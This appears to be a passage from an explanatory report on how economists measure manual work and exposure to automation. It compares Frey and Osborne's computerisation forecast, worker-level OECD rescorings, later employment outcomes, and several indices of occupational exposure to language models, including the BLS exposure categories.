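This is strong evidence against borrowing scores for routine work, but weaker evidence about manual work. RTI leaves out manual tasks because the surveys had only one question about them, on whether the job usually involves working physically for a long period. The answers are hard to believe. Only five middle-income countries scored higher than the United States, while Armenia and Georgia scored about as low as Belgium and France. People in different countries may interpret "working physically" differently. Lewandowski and colleagues advise caution and drop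 the measure from the rest of their analysis.

They also left out skilled farm workers in every country, because the surveys of poorer countries covered only towns and cities. This is the occupation where borrowed scores probably mislead most. It is reasonable to infer from how farms and factories differ that American scores understate manual work in poorer countries, but these surveys do not confirm it.

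### Rating the same tasks for 124 countries

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, took another approach. They kept O*NET's 18,797 task statements and asked whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of each task in each of 124 countries. Garg and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which produced about 2.33 million labels. For each task and country, the model chose one of four levels:

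| Level | Meaning | Counts as exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology offers no credible way to reduce labour on the core of the task | No |
| 1 | Technology can help but does not greatly reduce the labour needed | No |
| 2 | Technology can take over a meaningful part, with people still central | Yes |
| 3 | Technology can take over a large part or most of the task | Yes |

The definition includes cost and local conditions, so a task can be exposed in Germany but not in Kenya even if the work is identical. The model also recorded the main way technology would do each exposed task. One of the five options was physical execution, which covers robots and other machines that act on physical things.

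Applying the American labels everywhere would greatly overstate exposure in poor countries. In low-income countries, 43.2% of all labels would be "exposed" under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations also differs more from the American one in poor countries, with a median correlation of 0.76 in low-income countries and 0.95 in high-income countries. Physical execution accounts for about 5% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and about 25% in the richest, so an American score is especially likely to mislead about where machines could replace physical work.

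These results measure exposure to automation, not manual content. They also do not solve the problem of the farmer without machinery, because they are based on the same list of American tasks for every country. A full correction would need to account for both the conditions in which people do the tasks, which Garg and colleagues change, and differences in the tasks themselves, which Lewandowski and colleagues measure.

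The country labels perform well in some outside tests. They predicted firms' technology use better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23. Garg and colleagues made each prediction without using data from the country they were testing. But these tests used scores combined across many tasks. For individual tasks, the labels were only weakly associated with how much people in each country used Anthropic's chatbot Claude (about 0.02 on a standardised scale). Averages for a country or industry are therefore more trustworthy than the label for one task in one country.

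Estimating the manual share of employment in a poorer country requires local data on what people do at work, starting with the largest occupations. If half the workforce farms, a good survey of farmers would improve the estimate more than new scores for hundreds of small occupations. For countries without a survey, Lewandowski, Park and Schotte offer a cheaper substitute, a statistical model that predicts each occupation's routine task intensity from data on 46 countries. Predicting manual work the same way would require a better survey question.

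### The same occupation in another year

O*NET updates its ratings in batches, so some occupations have older ratings than others. Autor and Handel point out that this makes changes within jobs hard to track. A difference between two releases can come from a change in the work, new raters or a new method.

Release 31.0, for example, updated the ability ratings of only 17% of occupations. Suppose the need for manual dexterity had fallen by 0.20 points in every occupation since its last rating, and all occupations were the same size. The average would fall by only 0.03 points, because 83% of the ratings would be old. If the new analysts also rated the same work 0.10 points lower than the previous analysts did, the average would fall by 0.05 points, and a third of that fall would come from the change of analysts. If they rated it higher instead, the measured fall could shrink or become a rise.

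Comparing only the occupations with new ratings reduces the effect of the delay. To separate the effect of new raters from real change, the same analysts would have to rate both the old and new descriptions of each job.

Keeping each occupation's score fixed, as Autor and colleagues did for most of their 2003 study, avoids these problems but misses any change within occupations. The change in a manual share has two parts:

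M₂ − M₁ = Σᵢ sᵢ₁ × (mᵢ₂ − mᵢ₁) + Σᵢ (sᵢ₂ − sᵢ₁) × mᵢ₂

Here sᵢ is occupation i's share of employment, mᵢ is its manual share, and 1 and 2 are the two years. The first sum is the change within occupations, and the second is the effect of people moving between them. An invented economy with two occupations shows the difference:

| | Share of workers, year 1 | Share of workers, year 2 | Manual share, year 1 | Manual share, year 2 |
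|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers | 40% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Office workers | 60% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 44% | 28% |

The aggregate manual share falls by 16 points, of which 10 come from changes within occupations and 6 from the shift to office work. A study that used the year 1 scores throughout would find only the 6-point fall and would put the manual share in year 2 at 38% instead of 28%.

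Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, applied this kind of decomposition to about 7.8 million job advertisements published from 1950 to 2000 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words associated with five kinds of task. For example, "operating" and "equipment" indicated routine manual work, and "repair" indicated non-routine manual work. They used a language-processing program to add words with similar meanings.

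Mentions of routine manual tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.06 per 1,000 words. Across all kinds of task, 88% of the change happened within job titles and 12% came from shifts between them. The World Economic Forum's *The changing nature of work in the US* (2020) reports that managers' work became less manual over the century, and that standard data do not record this change because the job title stayed the same.

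Errors in matching advertisements to official occupations could exaggerate the change within them. In a test on recent online advertisements, Atalay and colleagues' program chose the same detailed occupation code as a commercial database only 36% of the time. But the 88% figure is for job titles, which come directly from the advertisements, so these errors are unlikely to explain it.

The size of the fall in manual work is much less certain, because word counts do not measure working time. Mechanical engineers and design engineers were among the five common job titles with the most routine manual words, so the words do not always indicate work with the hands. The advertisements also include too few jobs in construction, production and transport, where much of the manual work is. The 88% combines manual and cognitive tasks, so the figure for manual work alone could differ.

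If the work within occupations becomes less manual, old scores are likely to overstate the amount of manual work today, and current scores are likely to understate it in the past. Either set then makes the decline look too small. Fixed scores also rank an occupation too high if its manual work has fallen faster than in other occupations.

Asking workers the same questions every few years would avoid most of these problems. Atalay and colleagues note that a German survey did this between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, but that no existing American survey allows a comparable analysis. The National Longitudinal Surveys cannot yet show how work has changed over time, because the older and younger generations answered within about two years of each other and at different ages. The share of workers who spend at least half their time on physical tasks was 48.2% in the older generation and 47.2%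 in the younger one. Asking both generations again would show how their work had changed, although the results would also reflect ageing and moves to new jobs.

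## Manual skill in forecasts of computerisation

Economists have used one rating, finger dexterity, to support opposite predictions about machines. In 2003, Autor and colleagues used it to identify routine manual work, which they expected computer-controlled machines to take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013, journal version 2017), Frey and Osborne used it to identify work they expected to be hard to automate. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment.

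### How one rating came to have two meanings

The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and O*NET define finger dexterity in nearly the same way, as the ability to handle small objects with precise movements of the fingers. But the researchers asked different questions. Autor and colleagues wanted to know which jobs followed fixed procedures, so they examined occupations' average ratings in 1970 and the examples in the examiners' handbook. Many of those examples involved repeating one operation, such as packing fruit. Frey and Osborne wanted to know which problems engineers still had to solve, and robots in 2013 handled irregular objects badly and often could not recover after dropping one.

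Autor and Price's distinction between tasks and skills helps to explain why both uses are reasonable. Dexterity is a skill, but whether work is routine depends on the task. A factory worker who attaches hands to watch faces and a repairer who looks for the fault in an old watch both need nimble fingers. Only the factory worker does the same thing every time, which a dexterity rating does not measure.

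Both papers describe the economy with the same equation:

Q = (S + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Here Q is output, S is labour in tasks that computers can do, N is labour in tasks that they can't, and C is computer equipment. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much N matters. Because S and C are added together, a computer can replace a worker in the tasks in S. If a machine can do an hour's sorting for $8, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that. As computers get cheaper, pay for such work falls and people move to the tasks in N, where labour becomes more valuable because cheap sorting makes it more productive.

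The papers differ in what they put in S and N. For Autor and colleagues, S was routine work, including routine manual work, which they measured by finger dexterity. They applied the equation mainly to cognitive work and routine manual work because they expected computers to have little effect on non-routine manual work. Frey and Osborne argued that computers could now learn from data instead of following explicit rules, so S could also include much non-routine work. They limited N to three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Dexterity is part of perception and manipulation, so it moved from S to N.

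The data up to 1998 partly support the 2003 interpretation. In the 1990s, industries in which computer use spread faster also moved away from finger-dexterity work faster. The use of finger dexterity fell by about 4.8 centiles a decade more in an industry with an average increase in computer use than in one with no increase. For the 1980s, the estimated effect was about 1.1 centiles, too small to distinguish from zero. Autor and colleagues also found no link within occupations between the spread of computers and changes in finger dexterity.

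Technology can also make dexterous workers more productive without replacing them. Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues, in *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, estimate that the productivity of finger-dexterity skill grew rapidly over that period. A better typewriter, for example, lets a typist produce more pages. Higher productivity could raise or lower the number of people doing such work, depending on how much more output employers want.

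### Why manual service jobs grew

In 2013, the economists David Autor and David Dorn studied a shift in American employment from middle-income manufacturing to low-income service work. Frey and Osborne cite this research as evidence that most American job growth in recent decades had been in low-wage service occupations. Well-paid cognitive jobs were also increasing, while middle-income routine jobs were disappearing. Economists call this pattern polarisation.

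The usual explanation is that cleaning, care and similar services need flexibility and physical adaptability that computers of the time lacked. Cheaper computers therefore reduced the demand for routine workers without replacing cleaners or carers, and some people who would have worked in factories took service jobs instead.

This explains why service jobs survived, but their growth also required customers who wanted more services. If demand had stayed the same, the extra workers would mostly have pushed down wages.

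The growth of service work is compatible with the long decline in non-routine manual work that Autor and colleagues measured. Their index averages eye-hand-foot coordination across all workers, so it can fall when other jobs that need this coordination, such as farm work, shrink as a share of employment, even while the number of people in manual service jobs rises.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

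Frey and Osborne expected this protection to weaken. Their forecast was that computers would mainly replace low-wage, low-skill work, which would end the pattern of polarisation. They produced it in six steps:

1. They took the 2010 version of O*NET and combined its 903 occupations to match official employment statistics. After dropping occupations without ratings, mostly the "all other" categories, they had 702 occupations with 138.4 million jobs. The dropped occupations had another 4.6 million.

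2. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving each a 1 if it was automatable and a 0 if it was not. A 1 meant that the best equipment of the time could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about.

3. They chose nine O*NET variables to represent the three bottlenecks. For eight of them they used the level rating, because its example activities indicate what a machine would have to be able to do. The ninth records how often people work in cramped spaces.

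4. They trained a classifier, a statistical program that estimates how likely an occupation is to have the label 1, on the 70 labels.

5. They used the classifier to calculate a probability for all 702 occupations. These included the original 70, in case some of the labels were mistaken.

6. They added up employment in three groups. Occupations with a probability above 70% had 47% of jobs, those between 30% and 70% had 19%, and those below 30% had 33%.

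The classifier calculates a number f from an occupation's nine ratings and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne estimated f with a Gaussian process, which gives similar values to occupations with similar ratings. Unlike a simple weighted sum, it can capture cases where one rating matters only when another is high or low.

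Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. They repeated this for 100 random splits. The classifier scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.83 for a simpler linear version. A score of 0.89 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one automatable and one non-automatable occupation, the classifier would give the automatable one a higher probability of automation 89% of the time. The test is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct, because the same experts labelled both halves.

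The 47% includes every job in a high-risk occupation and none in the others, so a small difference in probability can determine whether a whole occupation is counted. Tyre repairers, at 0.70, count as high risk, while maids and housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69, do not. Frey and Osborne meant jobs that equipment could technically take over, "perhaps a decade or two" later. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, since that also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance.

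### What the dexterity ratings contributed

Frey and Osborne published the average of each variable in the three risk groups, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 100:

| Bottleneck | Variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Perception and manipulation | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Perception and manipulation | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
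| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Creative intelligence | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Social intelligence | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Social intelligence | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

The low-risk occupations needed the least dexterity, whereas they should have needed the most if dexterity were a strong protection against computerisation. Finger dexterity hardly separates the groups, because the gap between low and high risk is only 4 points and the standard deviation within each group is 10. For originality, the gap is 19 points. In these results, dexterity looks more like the marker of replaceable work that Autor and colleagues had used than the bottleneck that Frey and Osborne intended.

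Frey and Osborne argued that progress in perception and manipulation would determine how soon machines could do the medium-risk jobs, because those jobs have relatively high values on the three variables used for this bottleneck: two dexterity ratings and cramped work space. But both dexterity ratings are slightly higher in the high-risk group. Only cramped work space is highest in the medium-risk group, which fits the many installation, maintenance and repair jobs there.

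These averages do not isolate the effect of dexterity. Many manual jobs require little originality or persuasion, and their low ratings on those variables could outweigh any protection from dexterity. Oral surgeons have a 0.4% probability of computerisation, compared with 90% for roofers and 94% for cement masons. Oral surgeons need great dexterity too, but they presumably also score well on some of the creative and social variables. A fairer test would compare occupations that differ in dexterity but are otherwise similar.

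Frey and Osborne also had engineering reasons to expect high risks for manual work. They pointed out that companies can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the workplace. Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could always determine their location. Builders in Japan were making parts of houses in factories, where weather and uneven ground don't interfere with robots. Frey and Osborne also expected driverless vehicles to spread and robots to become cheaper. They forecast that the first wave of automation would include most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production.

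### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Most of the studies of AI that Putka and colleagues reviewed judge tasks or skills before drawing conclusions about occupations, whereas Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations directly. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks, some of them hard to automate. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do, to estimate a probability for each worker:

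1. They attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American workers in the survey. The survey's occupation codes were too broad for an exact match, so each worker started with several possible values.
2. They estimated how these values varied with the tasks people reported and with characteristics such as education, income and the size of the firm.
3. They gave more weight to the values closest to the estimate for each worker, then repeated the calculation until the weights stopped changing. If a worker's possible values were 90% and 30% and the estimate was 40%, the 30% would get more weight.
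4. They used the final relationship to predict a probability for each worker in the United States and 20 other countries.

With the same 70% cutoff, only 9% of American workers were at high risk. The average for all 21 countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. An earlier study had applied Frey and Osborne's occupation scores directly to Germany and put 59% of jobs there at risk.

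Arntz et al. found that risk was lower for people who worked with colleagues or spent time influencing others, and higher for those who used their fingers and hands more. Manual skill again went with higher risk, even though they started from probabilities that were supposed to treat dexterity as a bottleneck.

They illustrate their objection with two occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% could do their jobs without either.

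Such contact protects jobs less than these figures suggest. Cashiers deal with customers face to face, yet Frey and Osborne note that self-service technology had already replaced much of their work. Autor and colleagues made a similar point about cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's tasks though they could not make polite conversation. A machine can replace a worker without doing everything the worker did, if customers accept the change.

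The cutoff also has a large effect on the comparison. Frey and Osborne's probabilities were mostly very high or very low, while those of Arntz and colleagues were closer to the middle. An invented workforce with four groups of equal size shows the consequence:

| | Scored by occupation | Scored by worker |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 75% |
| Group B | 85% | 60% |
| Group C | 15% | 40% |
| Group D | 5% | 25% |
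| Average probability | 50% | 50% |
| Workers at 70% or more | 50% | 25% |
| Workers at 50% or more | 50% | 50% |

The average risk is the same in both columns, but scoring by worker halves the number above the 70% cutoff. With a 50% cutoff, there would be no difference.

Some of this movement towards the middle reflects real differences between people in the same occupation, but some probably comes from the statistical method. Predictions from this kind of model usually vary less than the values it is fitted to, because the survey answers explain only part of the variation. If they explained almost nothing, every worker's prediction would be close to the average and hardly anyone would be above 70%. The 9% is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the 47%, and any mistakes in Frey and Osborne's labels affect it too.

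*Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 study for the OECD by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also combined Frey and Osborne's expert judgements with the Survey of Adult Skills. According to the research blog beSpacific, the study found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% probability of automation, and another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%.

| Forecast | What gets a probability | Coverage | Share at 70% or more |
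|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Occupation | United States | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Worker | United States | 9% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Worker | 21 OECD countries | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | Individual job | 32 countries | 14% |

Lowering the cutoff to 50% would raise Nedelkoska and Quintini's figure from 14% to 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47%. The match is a coincidence, since the cutoffs and countries differ, but it illustrates how much a headline figure depends on the cutoff. Lowering Frey and Osborne's own cutoff to 30% would raise their figure only to 66%. The two OECD studies covered different countries and used different estimates, so the rise from 9% to 14% between them is not evidence that the risk grew in two years.

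### How employment changed between 2019 and 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast with what happened to some of the occupations. It takes 80 occupations from a study of how people use Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. These were the 40 for which the chatbot was most useful and the 40, mostly manual, for which it was least useful. Broady and colleagues matched 70 of the 80 to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and to OEWS figures for 2019 to 2024.

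| Risk in the 2013 forecast | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 | +22% |

The medians are calculated from the rounded changes that Broady and colleagues list for each occupation. On average, employment grew only in the low-risk group, which is consistent with the forecast. But the typical low-risk occupation hardly grew, and half the occupations in that group shrank. Wages rose most in the high-risk group, which does not suggest a general collapse in demand for those workers.

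A few unusual occupations also affect the averages. Employment of fashion and other models, to whom Frey and Osborne had given a 98% probability of computerisation, rose by 131%. Without them, the average change for the high-risk group falls from −3% to about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. The averages seem to weight every occupation equally, so dredge operators count as much as the far more numerous customer service representatives.

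Separating the physical jobs from the others gives a rough test of the forecast for manual work. Of the 36 high-risk occupations, 21 were among those with the least use for a chatbot, including roofers, dishwashers and forklift drivers. Employment in these 21 fell by about 3% on average. In the other 15, such as telemarketers and proofreaders, it fell by about 2%, or by 11% if the occupation "models" is excluded. Employment therefore seems to have fallen less in manual high-risk jobs than in most of the desk and sales jobs with similar probabilities of computerisation.

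In the low-risk group, most of the growth was in four occupations in which the chatbot had little use: prosthodontists (dentists who replace missing teeth), oral surgeons, ship engineers and supervisors of firefighters. Their employment rose by 27% on average, compared with 2% for the other 12. Two of the four combine great dexterity with professional judgement, which is consistent with the idea that manual skill protects a job when there are also other bottlenecks. Four occupations are too few to establish this, and prosthodontists, who had the largest increase, are a very small profession.

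Employment changed very differently even in similar manual jobs. The number of roofers rose by 5% while the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42%, although Frey and Osborne had given roofers the higher probability of computerisation. Demand for housing, changes in how employers describe jobs, or a shortage of recruits could matter more here than machines.

Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused any of these changes. The period includes the pandemic, when employment in the occupations with the least use for a chatbot fell by 9.5% in one year. By 2024 it was still 1.3% below its 2019 level. The sample is also unrepresentative, because it leaves out every occupation in which the chatbot was moderately useful. Its 70 occupations have roughly 12.5 million jobs, about 8% of the OEWS total.

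Employment alone cannot prove Frey and Osborne right or wrong, because their "decade or two" lasts until about 2033 and they forecast what machines could do. They expected most transport and logistics workers to be among the first replaced by machines, which looks premature because employment in transportation and warehousing grew strongly between 2015 and 2025. A fuller test would follow all 702 occupations from 2010 and weight them by employment. The 2018 revision of the occupation codes makes that difficult, which is why Broady and colleagues started in 2019.

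## Manual work in measures of exposure to language models

Cement masons are near opposite ends of two widely used rankings of occupations. Frey and Osborne put them at very high risk of computerisation. Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) found no task in the occupation that a language model could greatly speed up. The results do not conflict, because Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and software built on them.

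Manual occupations rank low on exposure to language models largely because of how researchers define exposure. The scores partly measure manual work, although most of the studies don't describe them that way.

### How physical tasks get a score of zero

Eloundou and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted O*NET's tasks into three classes:

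| Class | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A model cannot halve the time | Repairing equipment to correct defects found in an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Translating text |
| E2, exposure through added software | Software built on a model could halve the time | Searching an organisation's own documents |

The raters had to imagine a worker with a laptop, the software and hardware named in the task, and no other physical tools. The model could handle only text, up to 2,000 words at a time. The instructions give E0 as the answer for the repair example because the model has no physical abilities and more than half the task needs hands. The rating rules therefore put physical tasks in E0. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the most clearly physical or dexterous activities themselves and left the rest to hired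 raters.

Besides manual work, however, E0 includes tasks that depend on meeting people, such as in-person demonstrations, and mental work that a model speeds up by less than half.

An occupation's exposure combines the other two classes:

exposure = share of tasks in E1 + δ × share of tasks in E2

The weight δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a task counts toward exposure if it needs software that someone still has to build. Eloundou and colleagues mainly use 0.5. With a weight of 1, exposure is 100% minus the share of tasks in E0, so it is close to a non-manual share. The human raters put 53% of all tasks in E0, and GPT-4 put 44%.

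In 34 occupations, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 labelled any task as exposed. Apart from athletes, nearly all are plainly manual, including dishwashers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and roofers' helpers. Eloundou and colleagues also compared their exposure scores with older measures. Holding the other measures constant, occupations one standard deviation higher on Acemoglu and Autor's routine manual index scored about 0.11 lower, against an average of about 0.3. The researchers conclude that manual work is not exposed for now. Given the raters' instructions, these results mostly confirm that the raters applied the definition consistently.

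### Physical abilities in the Felten index

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started from abilities instead of tasks. They surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, about how closely ten applications of AI relate to O*NET's 52 abilities. The applications include translation, image recognition and playing video games, but none of them moves a physical object. Each pair of an application and an ability has a score from 0 to 1, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average:

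exposure = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼ × Iⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼ × Iⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the sum of ability j's ten scores, and Lⱼ and Iⱼ are its level and importance in the occupation. Felten and colleagues found that the applications relate most strongly to cognitive abilities. Physical abilities add little to the numerator but count fully in the denominator, so they lower the average.

If every cognitive ability had an A of 6 and every physical ability an A of 2, an occupation with a quarter of its weight on physical abilities would score 5, and one with three-quarters would score 3. In this simplified case, exposure equals 6 minus four times the physical share, so the index is a reversed measure of physical work.

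An occupation's exposure score depends on the balance of abilities it needs, not on how much manual skill it needs. Surgeons and meat slaughterers both need great dexterity, but Felten and colleagues report much higher exposure for surgeons, who also need deductive reasoning and problem solving. A low score is therefore a poor way to identify work that needs dexterity.

In 2023 the same researchers published a version for language models, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, which keeps only language modeling from the original ten applications. Its correlation with the original is 0.979, and the order of occupations hardly changed, probably because both versions mainly separate cognitive work from physical work.

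### Testing how much of exposure is physical

A single rule based on Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's physical scale matches GPT-4's older exposure ratings for 81.1% of tasks. Under this rule, a task has no exposure if it needs any physical interaction, even just looking around a site. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried all 64 combinations of cutoffs on their scales for thinking, physical work and regulation, and none matched the ratings better.

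The accuracy and error rates they report imply roughly this division of every 100 tasks:

| | GPT-4: no exposure | GPT-4: some exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Needs physical interaction | 40 | 15 |
| Needs none | 4 | 41 |

The rule is much more accurate than labelling every task as exposed, which would have been right 56% of the time. Most of its errors are physical tasks that GPT-4 labelled as exposed. Because the rule includes inspection and similar work, E0 corresponds more closely to the broad definition of physical work than to handling things.

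Later models can read images, run code and use other software, so some of the 2023 labels are out of date. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe 26.5% of the old E0 tasks as now "digitally achievable". That seems too generous, since their criterion allows tasks that involve handling things in a controlled setting. Only about 10% of the E0 tasks need no physical interaction, so most of the 26.5% must still involve physical interaction.

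Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, provide a second test. They had seven language models rate O*NET's tasks again under updated definitions, then compared the scores with *Working with AI*'s separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. In pairs of one physical and one non-physical task, the 2023 scores rank the non-physical task as more exposed 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The new scores do so 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the version.

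### An index with an explicit physical gate

The index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* makes the separation openly. A language model first decides whether a task requires substantial physical interaction. If it does, the task scores zero. Otherwise the model rates eight features from 1 to 10, such as whether software can simulate the setting and how easily someone can verify the result. The average rating S becomes a score from 0 to 100:

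score = (S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

The gate sets the scores of 40.7% of tasks to zero. The average score is 49.2 for office and administrative occupations and 8.2 for construction occupations. Dishwashers and stonemasons score exactly zero.

The correlation between this index and Eloundou and colleagues' scores for occupations is 0.88 across all tasks, but only 0.15 among tasks that pass the gate. The two measures agree mainly on which work is physical, and very little on which desk work is most exposed. Part of the drop may be statistical noise, because some manual occupations, such as stone cutters, have only one or two tasks left after the gate, too few for a reliable average. Even so, the 0.88 correlation is weak evidence that either index ranks office jobs correctly.

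### The official American categories

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combined five measures to help people plan careers. Besides those of Felten and Eloundou and their colleagues, it uses *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt and colleagues, a measure of Claude use by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, and Microsoft's measure of Copilot use from *Working with AI*. All five treat physical work differently from desk work:

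| Measure | Starting point | How physical work lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | Physical abilities have weak links to AI |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Physical tasks are in E0 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | Same classes as Eloundou and colleagues |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Use of Claude | Use counts only for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed |
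| *Working with AI* | Use of Copilot | A separate step classifies tasks as physical or non-physical |

The Bureau converts each measure to a percentile rank among occupations. For each of 831 occupations, it takes the median rank across the first three measures, which are theoretical, and the median across the two based on use. A clustering algorithm then sorts the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The Bureau estimated 211 missing scores, which affect 75 occupations.

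Manual occupations with little desk work should fall mostly into the low category, since every input points that way. Agreement among the five inputs is weaker evidence than it appears, because three rely on Eloundou and colleagues' definitions or labels.

The categories only compare occupations with one another. The Bureau warns that they do not forecast employment, wages, productivity, the adoption of AI or the replacement of workers. They also do not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that takes over their tasks. The theoretical measures assume the capabilities of AI from mid-2023 or earlier. According to the Bureau, an occupation in a low category is not necessarily safe from future technological change.

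### How design choices change the results

Mouchel and colleagues measured how much exposure estimates depend on choices that have little to do with AI's abilities. The table shows how many million Americans work in occupations with exposure above 0.5 as the weight on E2 changes. In the new index, E2 includes tasks that need a model to interpret images. The version in the table also adjusts the mix of models to follow observed use of Claude.

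| Weight on E2 (δ) | Workers, 2023 labels | Workers, new index | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million | 0.92 |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million | 0.92 |

With the 2023 labels, changing this one weight multiplies the number of exposed workers by 13. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right value, because it depends on how much to count software that has not been built.

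Purely manual occupations are the exception. If all of an occupation's tasks are in E0, it scores zero whatever the weight. Occupations that mix physical and desk work can change places, as in this invented example:

| | E0 | E1 | E2 | Exposure, δ = 0 | Exposure, δ = 0.5 | Exposure, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation P | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Occupation Q | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

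P is much more physical than Q but counts as more exposed when the weight is zero. A reader who used low exposure as a sign of manual work would then wrongly conclude that Q is more manual than P.

The scores also depend on the instructions given to the models. One version of the new index gives them news and research passages about each task, facts about the workplace, and a rule to label each task by its most time-consuming part. Before any adjustment to Claude use, these additions cut the number of workers with scores above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. With both the additions and the adjustment, general paediatricians fall from 0.48 under the 2023 labels to 0.05, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The rule about time probably explains much of the paediatricians' fall, since a model can write up an examination but cannot carry it out.

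### Why low exposure does not make manual work safe

Mouchel and colleagues caution against concluding from these rankings that manual workers have little to fear from AI. Their news and research passages describe AI in offices far better than AI in physical work, so a low score for a manual job may only mean that nobody has documented a use of AI in it.

Manual jobs with low scores can also include desk work. Mouchel and colleagues had evidence of Claude use for 1,288 tasks, and their adjusted index puts 23.6% of them in E0. Most of these include some drafting or record-keeping, but another part of the task takes longer. In the gated index, construction's average of 8.2 comes entirely from tasks that pass the gate. If those tasks score about 50 each, they make up roughly a sixth of construction work, weighted by importance.

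Some manual work also depends on knowledge that a model can supply. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that one of them used photographs and Claude to diagnose and repair plumbing at home without calling a plumber. They argue that customers pay plumbers partly for knowing which wrench to turn, and that untrained people could take over some of this work. One household's repairs are weak evidence, but if they are right, plumbers could lose business without any change in the exposure score for fitting pipes.

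The indices score each occupation separately, so they also leave out the risk of competition from other workers. If AI displaced office workers, some might look for manual jobs, which could hold down wages there. Occupations with similar exposure differ greatly in how easy they are to enter. In Eloundou and colleagues' data, jobs that need at most three months' preparation, such as dishwashing, have an average exposure of 0.06 and a median income of about $30,000. Occupations that require an apprenticeship have an average exposure of 0.04 and a median income of about $56,000. A displaced clerk could start washing dishes within weeks but would need years to qualify in a skilled trade. None of these studies measures how many people would make such a move.

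Scores for exposure to language models do not cover robots. A machine that could lay bricks cheaply would not change a bricklayer's score. Occupations with low exposure to language models tend to have high exposure to robots.

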